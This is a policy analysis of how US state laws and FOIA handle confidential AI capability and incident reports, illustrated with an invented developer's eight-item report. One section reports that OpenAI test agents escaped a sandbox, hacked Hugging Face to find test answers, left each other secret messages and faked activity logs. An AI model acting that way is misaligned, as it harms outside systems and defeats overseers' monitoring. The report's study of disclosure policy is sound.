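# Confidentiality, trade secrets and information hazards in AI capability reports to government

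## What do AI developers report to governments, and what in the reports is sensitive?

In a capability report, an AI company tells a government what one of its models can do that could cause serious harm, or what has gone wrong with it. These reports come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments began asking for them as the dangers became less hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

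California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three are concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union asks for comparable documents under its AI Act. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

Much of what the companies report to governments is kept from the public, for reasons that are easy to confuse. One page of a report can contain a method that a rival would pay for, a weakness that a criminal could use, the name of someone who did not agree to be named publicly, and a number that makes the company look careless.

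### What companies publish, file and volunteer

The most visible documents are the ones developers publish on their own websites. These include safety frameworks, which set out in advance how a company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares early frameworks and finds capability thresholds in every one it covers. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, at which the company promises tighter security for the model and stricter limits on its use.

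A transparency report comes later, with the release of a particular model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, specifies what it must contain, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

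Because these documents are public, outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Other documents go only to a government office. In California, companies submit two kinds of report in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. One is the report of a critical safety incident, which is short by design and gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company.

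The other is the internal-use risk summary, which developers file every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. It covers the catastrophic risk a developer sees in running its own models in-house, sometimes before any customer has used them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

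The term "critical safety incident" is narrow. In the text that AGORA reproduces, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, and all anyone needs to run a copy) counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same applies to loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can also qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many events that the public would call AI incidents could therefore happen without anyone having to report them to Cal OES.

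Developers also volunteer information before a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. These agreements let the government examine the models themselves, so its own testers may produce some of the most sensitive findings.

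A June 2026 executive order added a wider voluntary framework for pre-release access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders do not know what participating companies agree to hand over.

Developers also share warnings with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed these practices, describes an arrangement under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The institute found the details of implementation unclear. It also found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents, although the company regularly published accounts of malicious users it had banned. Less than a year later, OpenAI had made some of its own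 failures public and had a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### The vocabulary of secrecy

A public records law lets anyone ask for government documents, usually without giving a reason. A reporter could use California's law to ask Cal OES for its emails about an earthquake drill. The federal equivalent is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

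An exemption is a legal ground for refusing a public records request. SB 53 contains one, so if a reporter asks Cal OES for a company's critical safety incident report, the office can refuse without weighing what the report contains.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For example, a developer's method of preparing training data that gives the same ability with half the computing would qualify if only twenty employees had access to it. It would no longer qualify if the company posted it on its blog. SB 53 uses the term "trade secret" without defining it.

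The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The genome of a lethal virus is a standard example, because a more accurate sequence is more dangerous. The definition is so wide that his categories, as listed in the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards*, include an "embarrassment hazard". In debates about AI reports, people usually mean only information that would help somebody attack, steal or build a weapon. "Hazardous" has that narrower sense below, because under Bostrom's definition any company could correctly call its bad news a hazard.

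Redaction is the removal of parts of a document before its owner publishes or shares it. For example, a developer might publish its safety framework with the paragraph on how it protects its model weights blacked out. SB 53 would require the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows.

Classified information differs from the rest because a government restricts it to people with security clearances under formal national security rules. It might, for example, classify an intelligence estimate of which foreign service is trying to steal a company's weights. A company cannot classify its own documents, however closely it guards them, and classifying a document does not make it a trade secret.

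### An invented specimen

Real capability reports are mostly closed, so a made-up one has to stand in. Halden AI does not exist, and neither does its model H-7 or any of the other names and figures here. Five weeks before release, the company sends a government office this report:

1. The danger threshold. H-7 has crossed Halden's own line for cyberattacks, because it can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
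2. The test score. H-7 solved 41 of 50 intrusion exercises. A panel of human experts, with the same time limit, averaged 29.
3. The training compute and method. Training took about 3 × 10^27 operations, and used a new technique in which an older model writes and grades H-7's practice exercises.
4. The set-up that drew the capability out. With ordinary instructions H-7 solved 18 exercises. It reached 41 when testers gave it a particular set of tools and ran twenty copies in parallel. An annex gives the instructions and settings.
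5. An unpatched flaw in another company's product. During testing H-7 found a way into the file-transfer software of a firm named Corvane, which many hospitals use. Corvane has known for nine days and has no fix yet.
6. A safeguard and its failure rate. A filter blocks requests for help with intrusions. Halden's testers made 1,000 attempts to get past it and succeeded 60 times, a failure rate of 6%.
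7. The planned release date, 14 April.
8. The testers' names. Three outside specialists ran the exercises, and the report gives their names and employers.

The table sorts the eight items by who would gain or suffer if they came out.

| Item (all invented) | Valuable to a competitor? | Useful to an attacker? | Private to a person? | Embarrassing to Halden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold crossed | Slightly, as a sign of Halden's progress | Slightly, as a sign that the weights are worth stealing | No | Perhaps |
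| Test score against experts | Slightly | Hardly | No | No, it may even flatter |
| Training compute and method | Yes, above all the method | Not to a criminal; yes to a state building its own model | No | No |
| Set-up that drew the capability out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flaw in Corvane's product | No | Yes, until a fix is in place | No | No, though it is for Corvane |
| Safeguard's failure rate | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
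| Release date | Yes, until the day itself | No | No | No |
| Testers' names | Hardly | Slightly, as people to pressure or bribe | Yes | No |

The failure rate is the only item that is more or less just embarrassing. The flaw, the training method and the names are also each sensitive mainly for one reason, but the reason is different for each. Only the elicitation set-up (the tools and instructions that drew out H-7's full ability) would clearly help both competitors and attackers. The table's entry for the failure rate does not include a description of how the filter works, which rivals might copy and attackers might study.

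### Why the labels come apart

Commercial value depends on what a competitor could do with the information, hazard on what an attacker could do with it, privacy on how disclosure would harm an individual, and embarrassment on what customers, regulators and voters would think of the company. The same information can therefore be sensitive in one column and not in another.

A rival that learns Halden's filter has a failure rate of 6% learns nothing about how to build a better filter. Halden could object that customers might pay less for H-7 if they knew the rate, but that loss would come from buyers learning a fact about the product, not from a competitor copying it. Such a loss is hard to fit into a definition that depends on what competitors do not know.

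An attacker gains a little more from the 6% success rate. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance, fifty attempts would give a 1 − 0.94^50 chance of at least one success, or about 95%, so the figure reveals that repeated attempts are likely to succeed. But anyone able to make fifty attempts could find that out by making them. The list of the sixty attempts that worked, with their wording, would help an attacker much more. A report can include the rate and leave out the list. Sorting material by sensitivity one whole paragraph or document at a time would lose that distinction.

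The Corvane flaw, by contrast, is probably the most immediately dangerous line in the report, since a criminal could use it the same day, but it is not Halden's property. The software belongs to Corvane, the risk falls on Corvane's customers, and Halden gains no edge over other AI developers by keeping quiet. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The flaw doesn't fit the first two grounds, because neither the secret nor the security problem is Halden's, but public safety clearly covers it. Halden could redact the testers' names only if some other law protected them.

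Redactions are harder to interpret when a passage is sensitive for more than one reason. The set-up is both dangerous and commercially valuable, so Halden could truthfully give either reason for cutting it. A reader who sees only the redaction cannot tell which reason led the company to cut the passage, or whether it would have done so for the weaker reason alone.

The labels also expire at different times. The release date is worth hiding for five weeks. The flaw is dangerous until the hospitals install a fix, which may take much longer than Corvane needs to write one. The training method loses its value when rivals work it out for themselves, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The testers' claim to privacy outlasts the product cycle. Some items will become public anyway, because a large developer in California has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results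 by the day of release. Halden could therefore report the threshold and the score confidentially in March and publish them on its website in April.

### How a closed report becomes known

Someone may request the government's records under a public records law. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of the White House's voluntary framework and related records, then sued, as Allen (2026) explained on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reported that the government's reply withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total.

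When the government refused the request, it had to list what it was withholding. The public learned from the list that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, and that the government claims three separate exemptions for it. The request was for the government's own records, and no comparable request for a company's capability report has a known outcome.

The second route is compelled disclosure through a subpoena, a demand in a lawsuit, or an order from a legislature. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, which he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

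The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That figure became public as soon as the state had a reason to put it in a court filing, even though the communications OpenAI turned over were redacted.

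The third route is leak or theft, in which an employee of the company or the agency passes the report to a journalist, or an intruder copies it. Each office that lawfully receives a copy is another place where this can happen. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Facts can also reach the press without any document changing hands. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported the scale of the investigations at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere ten days after OpenAI published its six cases.

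The figures of six, over 80 and tens of thousands count different things. The six were incidents that OpenAI chose to describe, the 80 were losses of control in its testing, and the largest figure covers security incidents under investigation by several parties. The public cannot work out how the figures fit together, which is the simplest reason it has an interest in knowing more.

People who run health databases, and the patients whose records are in them, have a more pressing stake because they would want to know what kind of attack to expect. In the complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases of sensitive health information. He also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it.

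Legislators need the information for the slower work of deciding what the rules should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that advised the governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended both public disclosure and a system for reporting harmful events. The Legislature adopted much of that reasoning in SB 53, declaring that public trust would benefit from access to information about what frontier models can do. The state may soon collect much more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory outside testing throughout a model's development, though none of these is yet law.

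The public's interest in the contents of a report varies from line to line, as their sensitivity does. In the Halden report, that interest is strong for the threshold and the failure rate, which bear on whether the model is safe to release, and very weak for the testers' names. People might reasonably want to know whether the testers were independent of the company, but Halden could answer that without naming anyone. Hospitals have the best claim to be told about the Corvane flaw, and they need the warning before everyone else does.

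## Which AI reports do US state laws keep out of public records?

California, New York and Illinois have each exempted AI developers' incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from their public records laws. Only California's exemption is in force, and the other two start on January 1, 2027. Any evidence of how these rules work in practice therefore comes from eleven months in California.

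### The reports that California closes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.13 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (f) exempts three kinds of report from the California Public Records Act.

One type of exempt report is the critical safety incident report, which a developer must file with Cal OES within 15 days of discovering the event. Members of the public can also file these reports, through the same portal on the web page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the exemption covers their reports too. If a hospital technician reports that an AI agent has injured a patient, a journalist can't get the report from the state, but the technician can still share her own copy. The exemption only releases Cal OES from its duty to disclose, so anyone who writes a report, including a developer, remains free to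 publish it.

The internal-use risk summary is also exempt, as is a "covered employee report", a warning from an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The exemption protects the employee at least as much as the company, because in a safety team of fifteen the details of a warning may reveal who wrote it.

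SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the workforce. Late amendments narrowed it, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press). An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Her letter to the attorney general would not be a covered employee report, so subdivision (f) would not exempt it from disclosure. The attorney general would need another exemption, such as the one for investigation files, to withhold it. The narrow definition therefore gives her less confidentiality and denies her SB 53's special protection against retaliation, a result that seems unintended.

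### Who in government may read them

Internal-use summaries have the strictest handling rules. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and must protect the summaries from unauthorized access. SB 53 has no such rule for incident reports, though they are submitted through the same portal. The difference makes sense because an incident report is of little use if few people can see it. Cal OES or the attorney general may share incident reports and covered employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

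That list omits internal-use summaries. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in confidential summaries, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation. Yet the law gives Cal OES no express power to show him the summaries. To see them, he would have to either argue that his own staff have a specific need to know or subpoena the company for them.

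The list also omits cities, counties, other states and all private bodies. If an incident report described the flaw in Corvane's file-transfer software, Cal OES could send the report to the state's public health department but has no express power to send it to the hospitals that run the software. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring the developer itself to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

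Before forwarding a report, Cal OES or the attorney general must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. This requirement governs only how officials deliberate, so an official who carefully considers the risks of sharing the Corvane flaw and then sends it to every member of the Legislature has complied. SB 53 doesn't require a written finding or notice to the developer, and it doesn't require recipients to keep their copies secret. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, described legislators' copies as open to redaction for what companies call trade secrets. Officials could choose to make such redactions after considering the risks, but SB 53 neither requires them nor sets rules for them.

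### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), assigns the work to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The enacted version is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

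| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Exempt from public records law | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, covered employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, covered employee reports, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers |
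| Who receives incident reports, and how fast | Cal OES, within 15 days | The new office, within 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Who may read internal-use summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorized to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
| Who may pass on what | Cal OES or the attorney general: incident and employee reports | The office: incident reports and internal-use summaries | The agency or the attorney general: incident reports |
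| To whom | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any governmental entity | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Discretion | May send, but must "strongly consider" trade secret and security risks | May send at its discretion, and "may consider" those risks | May send, but must "strongly consider" those risks |
| Is a forwarded copy exempt? | No express rule | Yes, under the state's records law | No express rule |

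New York's office has the most freedom to share what it receives. It can send an internal-use summary to any governmental entity without regard to the developer's trade secrets. It must also consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general, which avoids the gap in California's law. New York also has the only express rule on forwarded copies, which keeps a report out of public records when it reaches another agency in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the act has no whistleblower provisions, so New York has no category for employee reports.

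Illinois exempts more kinds of document because it requires developers to produce more. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Section 15(f) keeps the unredacted report and the auditors' notes out of public records if the state holds them. The state may seldom hold them, because it has a right to request only the redacted report.

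Both newer laws contain what look like drafting slips. New York exempts a report on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file that report is in section 1422. A court could still apply the exemption, because section 1421 requires developers to have a framework for assessing internal-use risk, and the filed summary covers those assessments. The Illinois exemption would be harder to apply. It exempts covered employee reports "made under Section 30", but that section is about how the act relates to other laws, and nobody can make a report under it. The whistleblower rules are in section 20. A requester could argue that the exemption covers no employee reports, which would expose whistleblowers rather than companies. Illinois could correct the section number before anyone files such a report.

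Some of what developers file is open to the public. New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying the company and its main owners, and neither state's public records exemption lists that statement. Both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

### Where the exemptions stop

The California exemption covers reports but not what officials write about them. Suppose Cal OES staff write a memo on whether an event meets the threshold, email the governor's press office about it, and log how many reports arrived that month. None of these is a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". A journalist could request all of them, and Cal OES would need another ground for refusing, although it would presumably black out any passage that quoted the developer.

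Cal OES might argue that its memo needs the same protection as the report because it would reveal the report's contents. Illinois keeps both audit reports and "derivative documents" confidential, which shows that a legislature can cover derived material explicitly. Even so, the Illinois clause covers only what the auditor prepares, not what the agency writes. California's constitution also requires courts to read narrowly any law that limits public access to records. SB 53 calls for a liberal reading to support its purposes, but one of those purposes is "to create more transparency".

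Copies are a harder question, and the answer depends on who holds them.

- **Another California agency.** Subdivision (f) describes the exempt report by where the developer filed it, so a copy in the health department's files should still qualify. The Public Records Act also lets agencies share exempt material without losing the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential.
- **The California Legislature.** The Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, which has its own open records law with its own exemptions, among them one for correspondence with individual members. SB 53 did not amend that law. A legislator who received a report could probably refuse a request for it, though not on the strength of subdivision (f).
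- **A federal agency.** A state exemption has no force under the federal Freedom of Information Act. Once Cal OES sends a report to Washington, the federal agency has to justify any refusal under federal law. New York's rule on forwarded copies has the same limit, since it refers only to New York's records law.

Some reports may never reach a state. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with SB 53 without sending California anything. Public access to such a report would depend only on federal records law. New York, by contrast, requires developers that report under a federal standard to send the state office a copy at the same time, according to a guide to the state's act from IRMI, a publisher of reference material on insurance and risk.

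The 24-hour warnings also fall outside the exemption, because a developer that telephones a county sheriff and follows up with an email has not submitted a report to Cal OES. The sheriff would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions for police records.

If Halden volunteered its eight-item report to Cal OES, none of California's three categories would cover it. The report describes what H-7 can do before release, while the categories cover incidents, risk from use inside the company, and warnings written by employees.

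### Closing a whole category or weighing each record

Under the Public Records Act, the agency can withhold a record outside those categories only if it cites a specific exemption or shows that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

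Under that test, Cal OES would have good reasons to withhold the Halden report's details of the Corvane flaw, the set-up that drew out H-7's full ability, the training method and the testers' names. It would struggle to show that the public interest clearly favors withholding the fact that a safeguard fails 6% of the time. If the same figure appeared in an incident report, Cal OES could withhold it without reviewing it, and a court would ask only whether the document was an incident report.

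The Legislature had to justify that choice because the state constitution requires findings for any new limit on public access. It said the reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident. This is a serious reason, because a small office could easily misjudge which detail in a technical report helps an attacker, and it can't take back a mistaken release. It also has little time to argue with requesters during an emergency. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the reporting system is meant to get severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", and responders will be slower if they must first decide what the public may see.

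However, the finding supports a narrower exemption than the one the Legislature enacted. It concerns information that reports "may contain", which would justify withholding only those passages. It also cites the response to an incident, but that reason ends when the response does, and the exemption has no end date, so a report about a flaw that every customer patched in 2027 will still be withheld in 2040. The finding doesn't mention trade secrets, which SB 53 mentions repeatedly elsewhere. A blanket exemption could be defended on the grounds that companies write more candidly when nobody outside will read the result, but the Legislature did not make that argument, and developers have to file the reports anyway.

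Critics see the exemption as one of several concessions. CalMatters counted it among the law's shortfalls, noting that the public can't request the reports and that the yearly summary Cal OES must produce from 2027 will not identify the models involved. Winshell (2025) argued in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that the final version traded away provisions on safety and liability. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly supports part of this. The draft at that stage would have required annual outside audits of developers, but the enacted law does not. That matters for secrecy because confidential reports are easier to accept when someone independent has checked them.

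SB 53 is designed to inform the public through the frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish, as its supporters can point out. But those documents come out before or at a model's release, so they can't cover what goes wrong afterwards.

Even without the exemption, an incident report would give the public limited information because the form is so brief. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, pointed out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. The logs that would show how an incident happened stay with the company, and public records requests don't cover a private company's files.

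### The attack on Hugging Face

The exemption did not matter in the first large test of SB 53, in July 2026, because the state concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on its systems, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours. Days later OpenAI said the intruder was a group of its own models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays the company's account, in which OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The test ran with their usual safety filters off, in an isolated network connected to the outside only through a service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred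 that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in with stolen credentials.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, also quotes a Cal OES spokesperson, who said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

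Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't fit, because nobody has reported a death or injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED read that exclusion too broadly when it took it to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published the results of an outside investigation. According to Pho, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs look much like deception aimed at monitoring. It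 is arguable whether they also demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and Cal OES may well have been right in the end. But Snow testified weeks before the investigators published, so his answer to the legislators could not have taken their published findings into account.

Until November, the public learned little about the attack from the state beyond the official view that no report was due. That month, the attorney general's complaint drew on what OpenAI had told him. Hugging Face gave the first public account, OpenAI gave the second, and METR and Redwood added detail under limits that OpenAI had set. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Reuters later tied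 OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or the ones that Anthropic and Meta made public.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Any letters it sent to Cal OES would be harder to keep secret because Cal OES maintains that this was not a critical safety incident, and so the letters would not fall under subdivision (f)'s exemption for reports of such incidents. The office would have to justify withholding each passage under the ordinary test.

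The episode also showed how little legislators could tell from outside. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An empty file at Cal OES could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have failed to report incidents, and someone who can't see the file can't tell whether it is empty.

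Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. In September he told Pho that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

### What California may change

Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order asked for recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and expanded incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

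The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, and the Governor of California summarized them. The agency wants the state to require more information from developers about safety incidents. It also wants "transparency into automated AI R&D", meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. Companies would need verified plans for containing their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would make fast reporting more important, because officials need to know that a model has escaped before they can shut it down.

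*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others published eight days earlier, similarly argues that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It counts sorting that information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES. Sorting would become a problem under a wider definition. Press reports put the number of security incidents under investigation across the AI industry in the tens of thousands, and a threshold low enough to include them all would overwhelm the office.

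Neither goal requires the state to tell the public anything. If the Legislature widens the definition of a critical safety incident but leaves subdivision (f) alone, the state would receive a report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 15 days, but the report would be closed to the public, who would still depend on the victim or the developer to disclose the attack. California's data breach law already requires hacked companies to disclose breaches, as KQED noted. Developers could likewise publish a short notice that an incident had happened and give Cal OES the details in confidence. This would address the Legislature's stated concern about attackers and emergency response, provided the notice could wait until the flaw had a fix.

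Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills normally take effect the following January, as Moses pointed out, so a wider reporting duty passed in 2027 would begin in 2028 unless two-thirds of the Legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

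## What can US federal agencies withhold under the Freedom of Information Act?

Congress has never written an exemption for frontier AI reports, so a federal agency that wants to withhold such a report must justify doing so under the general records law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. FOIA lists nine exemptions, and an agency can withhold a passage only if one of them covers it. The outcome is much harder to predict than under California's blanket rule because it can depend on which agency holds the report, how the developer submitted it, and whether it is classified.

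### From the request to the answer

Suppose Halden AI sends its eight-item report on H-7 to CAISI, the testing body inside the Commerce Department, and a reporter asks the department for it.

FOIA applies only to agency records, which are documents that an agency created or obtained and still controls. These include the copy of the report in CAISI's files but not Halden's own copy. If CAISI's staff read the report through a portal that Halden runs and saved nothing, the department could answer that it has no record to release. A developer worried about FOIA therefore has a reason to prefer this arrangement.

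The department has 20 working days to answer, but agencies often miss this deadline. The government-wide backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), or ONCD, which coordinates federal cyber policy, reported a backlog of 144 requests in a quarter when it received 13 new ones. Halden's release date would probably no longer be news by the time the reporter got a reply.

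When an official reviews the report, she has to go through it passage by passage, because FOIA requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since a 2016 amendment, she may withhold an exempt passage only if she reasonably expects its release to harm the interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected stock phrases as evidence of expected harm and required reasons tied to the particular documents.

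If the department withholds the records, the reporter can appeal within the department and then sue. The judge makes a fresh decision, the government has the burden of proof, and the judge may read the disputed pages in private.

### What a company can keep private

Exemption 4 would be the main basis for withholding information in the Halden report. It covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential" and that an agency obtained from a person, which can be a company.

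From 1974, courts generally treated a company's information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the food stamp program. A grocers' trade association fought the release and won. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information given without that assurance also qualifies. Three justices would have kept some requirement of genuine harm.

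Under the old rule, the reporter would probably have got Halden's 6% failure rate, since no rival would gain much from knowing it. Now Halden needs to show only that it keeps the figure private and that CAISI promised confidentiality, which a testing agreement can promise in one sentence.

The reporter's best remaining argument is that a failure rate isn't "commercial". In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit held that information does not become commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences. Halden would answer that the rate describes a product it sells, and courts have read "commercial" broadly. The dispute could go either way. It would end if Halden published the rate, because a company cannot claim that information it has made public is confidential.

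The foreseeable harm test might bring back some of the old rule. In 2019, a federal court in Washington required an agency to explain how release would genuinely hurt the company's business. The same year, a federal court in California decided that the loss of confidentiality is itself the harm, which means agencies meet the test almost automatically. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

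Before releasing anything that Halden might call confidential, the department has to notify the company. A 1987 executive order by President Reagan requires agencies to do this, to give the company time to object, and, if they overrule the objection, to explain why in writing early enough for the company to go to court. Agencies put the details in their own rules. ONCD, which has received some of the most sensitive AI information, proposed its first such rules only in March 2026, in the Federal Register's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

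The notice goes only to whoever submitted the information. Corvane, whose file-transfer software has the flaw, submitted nothing, so the department would not have to warn it.

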